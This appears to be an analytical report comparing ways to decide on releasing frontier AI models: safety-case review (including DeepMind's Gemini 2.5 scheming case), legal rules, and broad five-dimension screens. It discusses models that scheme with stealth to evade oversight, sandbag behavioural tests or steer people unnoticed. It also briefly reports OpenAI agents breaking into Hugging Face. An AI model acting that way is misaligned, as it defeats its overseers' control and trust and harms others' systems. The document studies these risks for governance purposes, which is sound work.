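The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was a piece of research. DeepMind cited the case in the model card, and its Frontier Safety Framework makes external deployment depend on an acceptable assessment of capabilities. But the version of the framework the reviewers examined was published after both the case and the model card, and it describes the approach to misalignment as exploratory.

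The team applied the standard it thought right for a deployment decision, which affects how harshly to read the rest of the review. A research paper could leave many of the same gaps without doing harm, as long as nobody relied on it to release a model.

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the case. In another paper, it had described severe harm as incidents that significantly harm humanity and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers objected that a company making a safety claim now cannot wait for society to agree. They defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

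The top claim was also broader than the argument for it. In its diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. Most of the text concerned harm through scheming, and the abstract called the models only "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had intended the broad wording because it assumed its oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. The oversight was therefore central to the case, but DeepMind described it only in general terms.

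DeepMind also left the setting unclear. It said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's own staff or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It did not specify whether "the model" included the tools and memory people might attach to it. These details matter because a model that is harmless in a closed research environment could be dangerous if it has permission to change a widely used product.

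DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable sign that would show the case had expired sooner. Stealth draws on planning and on understanding what other people know. Developers also want both in a useful assistant, so during those months the company would be working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe.

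#### Premises and evidence

DeepMind based its claim that a model would need exceptional stealth on a comparison with its own staff. It reasoned that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the best human saboteurs to cause it. DeepMind labelled the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting it.

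They answered by citing two accidents. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a harmful change made by people who had the authority to make it and so didn't need to be stealthy.

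CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, since Knight Capital's losses fall below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. DeepMind might reply that both were accidents, whereas its argument was about sabotage. It could narrow the premise to deliberate harm, but then it would have to narrow the top claim too, because a misaligned model can do damage without hiding anything.

The other premise, that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness, was supposed to rest on expert consensus. DeepMind cited two works in support. One supports the idea that a scheming model needs some situational awareness, but does not establish how much. The other also discusses alignment failures that require none. The reviewers concluded that the literature shows that situational awareness is a matter of degree and is relevant to safety, but does not show at what level it becomes dangerous.

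DeepMind's safety case depended more on these premises because it needed to show only that the model lacked stealth *or* situational awareness. The case would fail if a model with just one of them could do severe harm, for example because its users supplied the information it lacked. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacked both abilities. That would be harder to prove, but the case would still hold if DeepMind were wrong about one of them.

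The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported narrow claims but weakly supported the broad claims DeepMind needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but it was much less clear that the model lacked the stealth that would matter in use. Only two of the five stealth tests provided substantial evidence. Another measured whether a model could steer people's decisions without their noticing. Current models did so 35–56% of the time, which gives little support for relying on human oversight.

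The eleven tests of situational awareness amounted to about three independent tests, because nine of them required the model to realise that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. A model could fail all nine for the same reason, such as giving up too early or using its tools badly, even if it understood its situation quite well.

The reviewers did not put numbers on any of this because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much. The two who weighed the evidence said that doing so forced them to examine it from different angles, but that the outputs were not directly useful. So Assurance 2.0's formal treatment of evidence added little to this review beyond discipline, and the review relied mostly on careful reading.

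#### Defeaters and counter-cases

The team's published list contains 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. It had acknowledged, for example, that AI acts faster than people, that AI might receive weaker oversight for economic reasons, and that the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. DeepMind still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate how much risk these doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable. Acknowledging defeaters helps readers, but a decision-maker also needs to know whether they are serious enough to stop the deployment.

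The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases. One challenged DeepMind's reliance on behavioural tests. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and tests of what a model does cannot directly show what it is able to do. For failures that could cause severe harm, engineers in other industries typically look for probabilities around one in a billion. Testing alone cannot establish that, because a tester would need about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure happens less than once in a billion trials.

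A decision-maker who would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure would need only about 3,000 trials without a failure, if the trials resembled real use. The amount of testing needed therefore depends on the risk threshold, which DeepMind had not set.

Another counter-case concerned human oversight. AI systems may produce more work than people can review, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. Reviewers also get tired and come to trust automated systems that are usually right.

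The third covered the company as well as the model. Tests of one version do not show that the next is safe, so the company needs controls over how it changes the model. It also needs to protect the testing software from tampering, give someone the authority to stop a deployment, and employ competent safety staff. The reviewers compared AI with aviation, cars, nuclear power and medical devices, where nobody treats product tests alone as sufficient.

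#### What the review cost

Four person-months of work costs little compared with developing a frontier model, but three months is a long time for a company that wants to release one. The reviewers spent part of that time on work that DeepMind could have done or supplied, such as analysing how critical the system was. They also found many of the main problems on their first reading, in the week after they studied the method. They suggest that a team in close contact with a developer could have sent the case back then and asked for the missing information.

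One round of comments is also only part of a full review, in which the developer answers the defeaters and the reviewers then examine the answers. Nobody knows how many rounds a typical case would take. The reviewers consider the gaps they found typical of the field at present, and they warn that a finished safety case does not guarantee that decision-makers understand the risks.

### The objection from safety engineering

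Feakins and colleagues work in safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases, and they think AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that most AI proposals treat the case as a justification that a developer writes after building the model, when deciding whether to release it. In other industries, engineers start the case when they start designing the system and maintain it until the system is retired.

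People trust aircraft engines partly because of testing, and partly because the designers made choices throughout development that reduced the chance of harm. A comparable safety case for an AI model would cover what the developer removed from the training data, whether it chose a design whose reasoning people can read, and how it would monitor the model after release.

Supporters of AI safety cases often cite their record in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues observe that this record is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI if developers leave out the practices behind it. The criticism is weaker against Buhl and colleagues, who, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, include the decision to develop a system and briefly discuss its whole life cycle.

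They also found mistakes in how researchers construct the arguments. One template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument that the evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues found the same fault in DeepMind's case. This is serious because the argument is what distinguishes a safety case from a system card with a list of test scores.

A badly made safety case can also do harm. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That answers the objection only if companies begin the case early enough for the evidence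 to change what they build.

One sketch of a safety case has the top goal that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The sketch divides the case by hazard, with two examples: a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims, and a model that can help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the developer has to make separate arguments, each with evidence, about its controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

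Safety cases are less convincing on how much risk to accept. Risk assessors usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. If they treat human extinction as infinitely bad, a model with even a tiny chance of causing it poses an infinite risk and could never pass. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop adding safeguards once the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no cost is disproportionate to reducing an infinite harm, so the rule has the same problem unless someone puts a finite limit on the harm or sets a probability below which the risk can be ignored.

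### Adoption by developers

The UK government's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its staff have since published templates for particular arguments, including one that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. Anthropic and Google DeepMind added safety cases to their safety frameworks. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a commitment from Anthropic's earlier policy to make an "affirmative case" that it had identified the main risks from misaligned models and reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy, but it still publishes risk reports, some of which the evaluation organisation METR has reviewed.

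OpenAI turned to this method later, after its agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July. In its September guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could soon make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity.

Those guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they did not cover internal or external deployment. They dealt with containment, monitoring and training that rewards the right behaviour. OpenAI also recommended that developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set levels at which a run must stop. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, any of them should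 be able to veto the run, and the managers in charge of training should answer for the case in their performance reviews.

In its post of 18 November, OpenAI confirmed that it uses safety cases and described how its reasons for thinking a model safe change over the model's life. During research, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies heavily on monitoring and on keeping the model off the live internet. As the model gains access to real work, it relies more on evidence of alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. This partly answers the complaint that AI companies think about safety cases only at release. A reviewer following Assurance 2.0 would next want to know which decisions each case supported, and need to read the cases.

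At the end of November OpenAI went further and proposed that developers across the industry should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, as well as before releasing them (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

OpenAI has also agreed to give outsiders much closer access than DeepMind's reviewers had. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data and intermediate versions of a model, and talk to the engineers responsible. With that access, they could answer questions that Barrett and colleagues had to leave open, such as how a model is overseen in practice. But the assignments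 ITPro lists concern the models, the monitoring and OpenAI's own alignment tests, and an evaluator could complete all of them without reviewing a safety case.

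## Deciding by technical, legal, economic, political and social criteria

People who favour a broad screen would check a system against a fixed set of technical, legal, economic, political and social criteria before release, and a serious failure on any of the five could stop the deployment. They think the decision should include questions that even a convincing safety case may not answer, such as whether the developer had the right to use its training data or whether the system will put thousands of people out of work.

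### Why capability tests may not be enough

Some of the clearest evidence comes from ordinary AI systems in schools. *Beyond Model Readiness* describes two projects in a large national public education system that produced promising models but stalled for reasons that had little to do with the models.

One project estimates young children's body measurements from ordinary photographs to help staff decide which children to refer to a specialist. The team had data and an early model within two months. Collecting data at more schools then took over six months longer, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at each school and work around the school calendar. About a dozen schools have used the system so far.

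The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs that they may struggle to learn. Before allowing wider use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see the risk scores, a comparison with existing screening, rules against stigmatising labels and a formal process for referring children to someone qualified. Making the model more accurate would meet almost none of these conditions. If a school has nobody who can help the children the system flags, even correct warnings may leave those children with a label and no support.

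Two cases from one school system cannot show how common the problem is, and neither involved a frontier AI system. The obstacles were also mostly within the institution that would use the AI. These obstacles are a good reason for a school to wait, but they don't show that a developer should withhold its model from everyone.

Testing a model alone would also miss how people change their behaviour around it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a model that ranks job applicants. The model influences recruiters through its scores and through which applications they see first. A recruiter who is short of time may read only the top of the list, so a small difference in score can decide who gets an interview.

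Capability tests also leave out benefits. Fourie (2025) argues in *Deciding How to Respond* that AI regulation has concentrated on risk and has few tools for assessing how a system would benefit people. The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act listed six policy problems. Only one was about failing to make the most of AI, and the Commission described it mainly in terms of Europe's competitiveness. A broad screen could take benefits into account, which would sometimes strengthen the case for releasing a system.

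### The five dimensions in full

The table gives one workable version of the screen. The results in the fourth column are examples, and a decision-maker would need to define terms such as "serious harm" before seeing any evidence.

| Dimension | Question | Evidence | Result that should stop deployment | Who can judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | What can the system do, how does it fail, and do its safeguards hold? | Capability tests, red-teaming, tests of the whole product | Testers cannot rule out a dangerous ability, and attackers get past the safeguards | Evaluators from outside the development team, with specialists in each hazard |
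| Legal | May the developer lawfully build and offer it in each place where people will use it? | A register of legal duties, records of where the training data came from | The law bans the intended use, or the developer had no right to essential data | Lawyers in each jurisdiction, and ultimately regulators and courts |
| Economic | Who gains, who pays, and can the user afford to keep it running? | Pilot results, studies of jobs and prices, long-term budgets | Large losses would fall on people who have no say and no compensation | Economists, competition authorities, insurers, affected workers |
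| Political | Who gains power through the system, and who can check them? | Ownership and access rights, tests of manipulation, investigations of real campaigns | One company or government could secretly use it to steer public opinion | Legislatures, election authorities, independent researchers |
| Social | How does it affect daily life, trust and different groups? | Field studies, results broken down by group and language, consultation | One group would suffer serious harm with no way to appeal or obtain redress | Social scientists, equality bodies, the people affected |

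The technical dimension covers ordinary failures as well as everything in the threshold method. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, point out that the same language model can power an assistant that only reads records or an agent that may change them. They want testers to examine the assembled system, including its real connections to other software. They also warn that an overall accuracy score can hide a few unacceptable errors. An agent that handles a million requests a year with 99.9% accuracy gets 1,000 wrong. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the errors are misspelt names or payments to the wrong account.

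For the legal criteria, Cuneo and colleagues propose a register that separates laws and regulations from contracts, professional duties and the organisation's own policies. Each entry has a source, an owner and a status. The separation matters because a company can change its own policy but cannot waive a law, and the hope of higher revenue doesn't excuse breaching a law or a professional duty.

Economic criteria matter because a system may cost its user more than it is worth or impose costs on others. Cuneo and colleagues assess the first problem by comparing the system with a credible alternative, such as conventional software or a service that people provide. *Beyond Model Readiness* adds the question of whether an institution can pay for maintenance and retraining after the pilot, which no standard model test covers. But a private company that buys a wasteful tool mostly harms itself,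 so the waste is a weak reason for anyone else to block a release. The case for intervening is stronger when the costs fall on workers, customers or taxpayers who did not choose the system.

Political criteria are the hardest to judge from test results. A test can show how persuasive a model is, but not who will control it. A reviewer would also need to know who can change the model's hidden instructions, who can cut off customers, and whether a government has bought special access. The developer is a poor judge of these questions because its own power is one of the things being assessed.

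People affected by an AI system often know things about its social effects that specialists do not, but they need information they can use. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a short summary of a system's risks and benefits with the help of three focus groups. They then asked 235 people to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed system, using either the card or a full impact report. The participants included AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public, and in each of these groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The study measured how well people understood and argued about a system, so it cannot show that they would make better deployment decisions. It suggests that lay people can take part in those decisions if developers explain the system well.

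### What the law requires before release

Legal criteria are the most definite of the five, though they vary by jurisdiction and most apply only to the largest developers.

The EU's AI Act classes the risk of AI systems as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal. It bans practices whose risk is unacceptable, such as social scoring and manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. Because these bans apply to particular uses, the developer of a general-purpose model has to consider what its own products do and how it markets them, as well as what the model can do.

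The Act also has rules for general-purpose models. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation.

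That presumption may become outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules assumed that the strictest duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In 2025 they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update the threshold.

#### The EU Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that refuse to sign the code must still comply with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

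The safety chapter contains an explicit go or no-go rule. In the English text that appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the procedure has four main steps:

1. For each systemic risk, the developer normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.
2. The developer explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It also has to justify that method.
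3. It applies the tiers with a safety margin, to allow for flawed tests, later improvements and defeated safeguards.
4. It proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

Before putting the model on the market, the developer must also send a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report explains why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins the developer used and what foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasoning. It also describes how the developer made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

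The Code is stricter about how companies decide than about how much risk they accept. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose their own risk tolerance but must set the criteria in advance. The Code also sets no minimum safety margin, requiring only that the margin be "appropriate" to the risk. Two companies could therefore follow the same steps with similar models and reach opposite decisions. The AI Office can compare their reasons, which outsiders usually cannot do.

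Future of Life Institute (2025) compared company policies with the Code's go or no-go rule, covering eight developers. It listed safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

Developers that sign the copyright chapter agree to collect only training data they can lawfully access, to respect machine-readable restrictions on web crawling, and to avoid sites that authorities have flagged for copyright infringement. They also need a contact point for complaints.

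#### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, but they do not need a regulator's approval to deploy.

OpenAI's California framework is its Frontier Governance Framework, which applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only where a model might evade the company's oversight. Most internal use therefore falls outside it, although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers more of that use.

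New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it centres on written safety protocols and reports of serious incidents, so developers that already follow that law should find many of the duties familiar. They will still have to check New York's requirements separately.

#### No complete screen in use

None of the company frameworks, laws or codes discussed so far combines all five criteria in a single test. OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover part of the political criterion by tracking harmful manipulation. The EU Code suggests that developers consult communities and study markets, but it treats the results as evidence about systemic risk. It does not require developers to show that a release would leave workers or competitors no worse off.

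OpenAI's published rules count economic damage as severe harm if a single incident causes losses of more than $1 billion. But none of the company frameworks discussed so far sets a limit on slower economic effects, such as lost jobs or weaker competition, that could stop a release. Companies may weigh such effects in private, and a regulator somewhere may use a wider test.

### Proposals for a wider screen

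Several researchers have proposed broader screening criteria. Their proposals differ mainly in whether they assess a particular deployment, the institution that will use the system, or a government's response to it.

#### A licence for each deployment

*AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes a licence for each deployment, such as one model doing one clinical job in one hospital. An assessor first describes the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people who oversee it, the technical controls and the intended use. Standard tests and documents then produce five scores between 0 and 100.

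- Risk covers the likelihood and severity of harm to individuals, infrastructure or the public.
- Alignment is about whether the system's behaviour fits its intended goals, professional norms and regulations.
- Externality covers effects on third parties, including discrimination, job losses and geopolitical effects.
- Control measures how reliably people can override, restrict or shut down the system.
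- Auditability depends on how complete and trustworthy the logs and records are.

In high-risk settings, every score must reach a threshold that the authorities set for that sector and jurisdiction. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must reach it too. If the threshold for control were 70, a system that scored 75 with an interval from 68 to 82 would fail the safety-critical requirement.

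The system then receives approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. Approval comes with a signed digital certificate that has an expiry date and that the authorities can revoke after an incident or a major change. Insurers could decline to cover any system without a certificate. The paper describes this as the most powerful means of enforcement, because a hospital that cannot insure a system will probably not use it.

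The proposal defines risk and externality as amounts of harm but requires a high score on both, so a more dangerous system would seem more likely to pass. Presumably a high score is meant to indicate low harm, but the paper does not explain this. The proposal also combines racial discrimination, unemployment and geopolitics into a single externality score, and probably few people, if any, could judge all three.

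The paper also overstates how well its proposal would prevent fraud. It would give each piece of evidence a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would reveal whether someone edited an audit after the decision, but not whether the auditor's original report was false, because a false report would also have a valid hash.

#### Whether the institution is ready

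*Beyond Model Readiness* assesses the institution that will use a system and assumes that somebody else has tested the model. It has five conditions:

| Condition | What the institution needs |
|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | A clear approval process, trained staff and a system that fits their work |
| Data maturity | Representative data that it can lawfully obtain, share and update |
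| Human oversight | Qualified people who can review results, override them and refer cases |
| Fiscal sustainability | Money for operation, maintenance and retraining after the pilot |
| Regulatory readiness | A settled legal basis, consent procedures and a way for people to challenge decisions |

The verdict is one of four stages, from "not ready" to "ready for broader deployment". A gap may block deployment, limit it to a pilot, or only require monitoring. For example, the project may have to stop if nobody knows whether two agencies can legally share children's data, while a small pilot with closer supervision could be reasonable if only some of the staff are trained.

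The paper recommends that technical staff, compliance experts, frontline workers and an outside reviewer carry out the assessment together before anyone authorises a pilot, and repeat it before each expansion. The assessment leaves out public trust and political will because a project team can do little about them. This keeps the method practical, but it also means that a system could count as ready for broader deployment in a place where the public strongly opposes it.

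#### A structured public debate

Fourie's framework helps governments decide how to respond to an AI system. It organises a debate in three stages:

1. Policymakers, together with representatives of the other groups, set the limits of the debate, choose participants and agree what to do if they cannot reach consensus.
2. A wider group discusses how the system would affect people's abilities and opportunities. For each topic, such as health, education or work, they record whether it clearly enables people, clearly constrains them or has mixed effects.
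3. The facilitators who ran the debate report on whether it followed the rules, and interpreters assess whether it represented everyone's views fairly. The decision-makers then reach a conclusion under the agreed rules and publish their reasons along with any dissent.

The participants include affected people who respond to an open invitation, the system's developers, and experts who do not work for the developers. During the debate, the interpreters explain technical points and help affected people express their views. The government can then choose anything from an awareness campaign to a binding law.

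Fourie says the framework is not a certification tool. He expects it to take a lot of time, although he does not think the cost would be prohibitive. The framework could help a government decide which harms a screen should cover, but it would be too slow and open-ended to run before every new model release.

#### A design for one use

An organisation using the AI-GRACE method starts with its goals and legal duties for one use of an AI agent. It then looks for risks in seven areas, including value, human impact, privacy, security and the law. Next, it works out which tests and controls it needs and whether it already has them. It marks each capability as sufficient, partly sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. Owning a good testing tool is not enough, because the tool may be unsuitable for this use or the system may fail the test.

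The assessment ends either with a list of what the agent may do and when it must refer a case to a person, or with a decision to withhold authorisation. An agent with less independence can be the better choice if it delivers the same benefit at lower risk. Cuneo and colleagues cover four of the five dimensions fairly well but say little about political power.

#### How much anyone has tried

| Proposal | What it assesses | Output | Use so far |
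|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Deployment Authorisation* | One deployment in one sector and jurisdiction | Approval, conditional approval or refusal, with a revocable certificate | On paper only |
| *Beyond Model Readiness* | The institution that will use the system | One of four stages | Drawn from two real projects, but without an independent test |
| Fourie | A system's effect on society | A public record of arguments, dissent and a policy decision | On paper only |
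| Cuneo and colleagues | One use of an AI agent | A set of permitted actions, or no authorisation | A fictional bank |

*Beyond Model Readiness* has the best practical grounding, because its five conditions describe problems that real projects ran into. But the paper derives these conditions from the same two cases it uses to illustrate them, so their good fit with those cases is weak evidence for the method. A proper test would apply the method to new projects and check whether it predicts which ones stall. The paper calls for independent teams to repeat the work in other sectors and countries.

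Nobody has yet shown that any of these screens leads to better decisions than capability tests or a safety case. The argument for them is that narrower methods leave out some harms, and that people may notice more of those harms if they have to look for them.

### Criteria that are hard to measure

Many economic and social effects appear only after people have used a system for a long time. Before release, a developer can only forecast effects such as job losses, and those forecasts depend on prices, competitors and employers' decisions.

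Better tests of a model will not show its effect on society. Fourie cites a review of about 100 AI safety evaluations, which found that no single evaluation could reliably measure that effect. A test might show how often a model gets facts right, but researchers would have to study people to learn whether a misinformation campaign changed their opinions.

Even good evidence may not settle whether to deploy a system. Fourie proposes using the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as a starting point for debate, and cites a study that found AI could help achieve 134 of their 169 targets and hinder 59. Those figures add up to 193, so AI could both help and hinder at least 24 targets. A panel considering one of these could find evidence for whichever verdict it preferred.

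Supporters can reply that technical criteria also involve judgement. The EU Code lets developers describe a risk in words, for example as unlikely but high-impact, when they cannot give a number. Leaving out a harm because nobody can measure it precisely treats it as zero, which is usually a bad estimate.

That is a good reason to include such criteria, but a weaker reason to block a release because of them. If the evidence is poor and the developer could reverse the deployment, a limited, carefully monitored pilot would often be more sensible than a refusal, because it would produce the missing evidence. A refusal is easier to defend when the possible harm is severe and the developer could not undo it.

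### Abuse of political criteria

A government could block a chatbot for answering questions about official corruption and claim to be protecting public order. An established company could lobby for criteria that its smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Both would be easier with vaguer criteria.

The organisation that runs the screen could also become a problem. *AI Deployment Authorisation* predicts that its certificates would bring "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents", meaning profits from controlling something everyone needs, and presents both as strategic advantages. But a political criterion should examine any organisation with the power to decide which AI systems may operate and to charge for permission.

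Leaving politics out of the decision also has risks. If nobody asks who gains power from a release, the companies with the most influence will probably gain more power. Fourie warns of "regulatory gifting", in which governments weaken or redirect regulation to benefit the companies they regulate. He thinks this is especially likely when a government relies on principles it cannot enforce.

Fourie's procedure offers some protection. The participants agree the rules before they debate the system, the facilitators report on whether everyone followed them, and the final record includes minority views. These measures would help where people can criticise the result, but they would do much less under a government willing to hold a consultation and ignore it.

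Narrow wording may be a better safeguard. The question "Could this system damage national unity?" gives an official almost unlimited discretion. A narrower question such as "Can anyone change how the system answers political questions without telling users?" has a factual answer and applies equally to the government, the opposition and the developer.

### Specifying the context first

A more basic objection is that a general-purpose model has no single context to assess. One company may use it to sort job applications while another uses it to write advertisements. *AI Deployment Authorisation* sets thresholds by sector and jurisdiction, so a model used in 50 sectors and 100 countries would need 5,000 assessments, even if each sector had only one use for it.

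Holmes and colleagues recommend specifying the context first. They use "deployment" to mean an organisation adopting a tool in its own workplace, so their method applies to a decision usually made after the developer has released the tool. The organisation finds out what matters to the people who will use the system, be accountable for it or be affected by it, then turns those concerns into things an evaluator can observe.

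Their example is a publicly owned railway that wants to use AI to screen applicants for jobs as rail operations controllers. The railway has 1,000 employees and hires for these safety-critical posts across 20 regions, often under time pressure. The AI tool ranks the applicants, and staff can ask a chatbot about them.

The team begins by mapping how the railway currently hires people. It collects policies and the supplier's documents, and interviews recruitment staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. A language model can help summarise the documents, but the team usually has to talk to people to learn about unwritten shortcuts and pressures.

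It then matches each concern with something to measure:

| Concern | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Does the tool save staff time, or does it create more work? | Productivity |
| Do staff depend on it too much and lose important skills? | Over-reliance |
| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability |
| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity |

The team also separates what it can learn by testing the model from what it has to observe in the workplace. It could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare how the tool ranks them. To measure over-reliance, it would have to watch whether recruiters ever disagree with the tool, possibly for months.

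The team records all this in a Context Brief, which also lists the decision points, the main uncertainties and the evidence the railway still needs. The brief ensures that the later evaluation answers the railway's own questions. It does not contain final measures or thresholds, so the railway cannot use it to decide whether to go ahead. Holmes and colleagues use the railway only as an illustration and report no comparison between organisations that wrote a brief and those that did not.

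This reply works best if developers and users divide the decision. Before release, the developer would judge what is much the same everywhere, such as dangerous capabilities, the right to use the training data and who controls the model. Each hospital, bank or railway would then assess the effects of its own use. The EU Code already extends the developer's assessment slightly beyond the model, to the other software and computing power that people will foreseeably combine with it.

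Many users would need help to do their share of the evaluation. Holmes and colleagues note that organisations often have no evaluation staff and use whatever tests are available, which rarely cover what they care about most. A developer could require customers to complete an assessment before using the model for sensitive purposes. It could enforce this requirement while the model runs only on its own servers, but not after publishing the weights.

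Some harms would also go unnoticed in every local assessment. If 500 companies each used the same model to replace two clerks, each company's brief might accurately describe a small change, but 1,000 people would be looking for work in the same shrinking occupation. A labour ministry might notice the pattern in its employment figures some months later, but the developer could notice it sooner because it can see how all its customers use the model.

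## How the broad screen compares with safety-case review

A broad screen and a safety-case review can find different problems in the same release. The example below uses an invented deployment and invented numbers.

A developer wants to offer a coding agent to 40 suppliers of hospital software, such as systems for prescribing drugs. The agent would run on the developer's servers for a year. It could read a supplier's code, write changes, and write tests for them. An engineer at the supplier would have to approve each change before it reached a hospital. The developer expects the agent to make 240,000 changes during the year.

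Sujan and Habli (2023) note in *Changing the patient safety mindset* that manufacturers have had to submit clinical safety cases for health software in the NHS in England since 2013. A manufacturer's case would cover its own product, so the agent's developer would still have to decide whether the agent was safe to release.

### What each method finds in the hospital example

A screen with technical, legal, economic, political and social criteria might produce these results:

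| Dimension | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Safeguards against hacking hold up in red-teaming. Suppliers test every change, and an engineer approves it | Pass |
| Legal | Error logs sent to the developer can contain patients' records, which the hospitals' contracts forbid | Remove patient data from the logs |
| Economic | Suppliers plan to cut engineering jobs, and hospitals would bear the cost if nobody could maintain the code | Suppliers keep enough engineers to work without the agent |
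| Political | The suppliers serve 70% of the country's hospitals, and the developer could withdraw the agent at will | Six months' notice of withdrawal |
| Social | The test data includes few children, so wrong doses for children are more likely to go unnoticed | Add children's records |

The screen would approve the agent with four conditions. The screen's weakness is in its technical row. Suppliers test the changes and engineers approve them, but the screen doesn't require the assessor to examine whether the two checks work well together.

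Safety-case review requires the developer to explain why its checks keep patients safe. Suppose the developer claims that the agent will put fewer than one dangerous fault a year into hospital software. It estimates that one change in 10,000 will contain such a fault, which makes 24 a year. If the tests miss 10% of these, 2.4 remain. If the engineers then miss 10% of those, 0.24 a year remain, or about one every four years.

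This calculation assumes that engineers are good at catching the faults that the tests miss, which is doubtful for two reasons. The agent writes both the code and the tests, so if it confuses milligrams with micrograms, the test may contain the same mistake. A busy engineer may also approve a change without looking closely because it has passed its tests. If the engineers catch none of the faults that get past the tests, the total rises to 2.4 a year and the developer's claim is false. The developer could then have people write the tests for dose calculations.

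However, the safety-case review would probably miss most of the screen's other findings. The claim is about dangerous faults, so the reviewers would have little reason to ask about jobs, contracts or the developer's power over its customers. They might notice the shortage of children's records, because that affects how many faults the tests catch.

Both methods could miss a problem that develops only after release. Suppose the agent tends to choose the same free software library for sending messages between hospital systems. After eight months, 30 suppliers depend on it, and a security flaw in the library exposes most of the country's hospitals at once. Someone might have foreseen this, but neither method ensures that anyone would.

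An invented example cannot show how often each method succeeds. A better screen could include a question about whether the checks are independent, and a safety case could contain a broader claim. But somebody has to think of the screen's question in advance, while in a safety case, requiring the developer to justify the number leads reviewers to that question.

### The two methods point by point

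| | Broad screen | Safety-case review |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Many kinds of effect, usually in less depth | The harms in the top claim, in depth |
| Burden of proof | The developer supplies the evidence on a list | The developer shows that its evidence establishes the claim |
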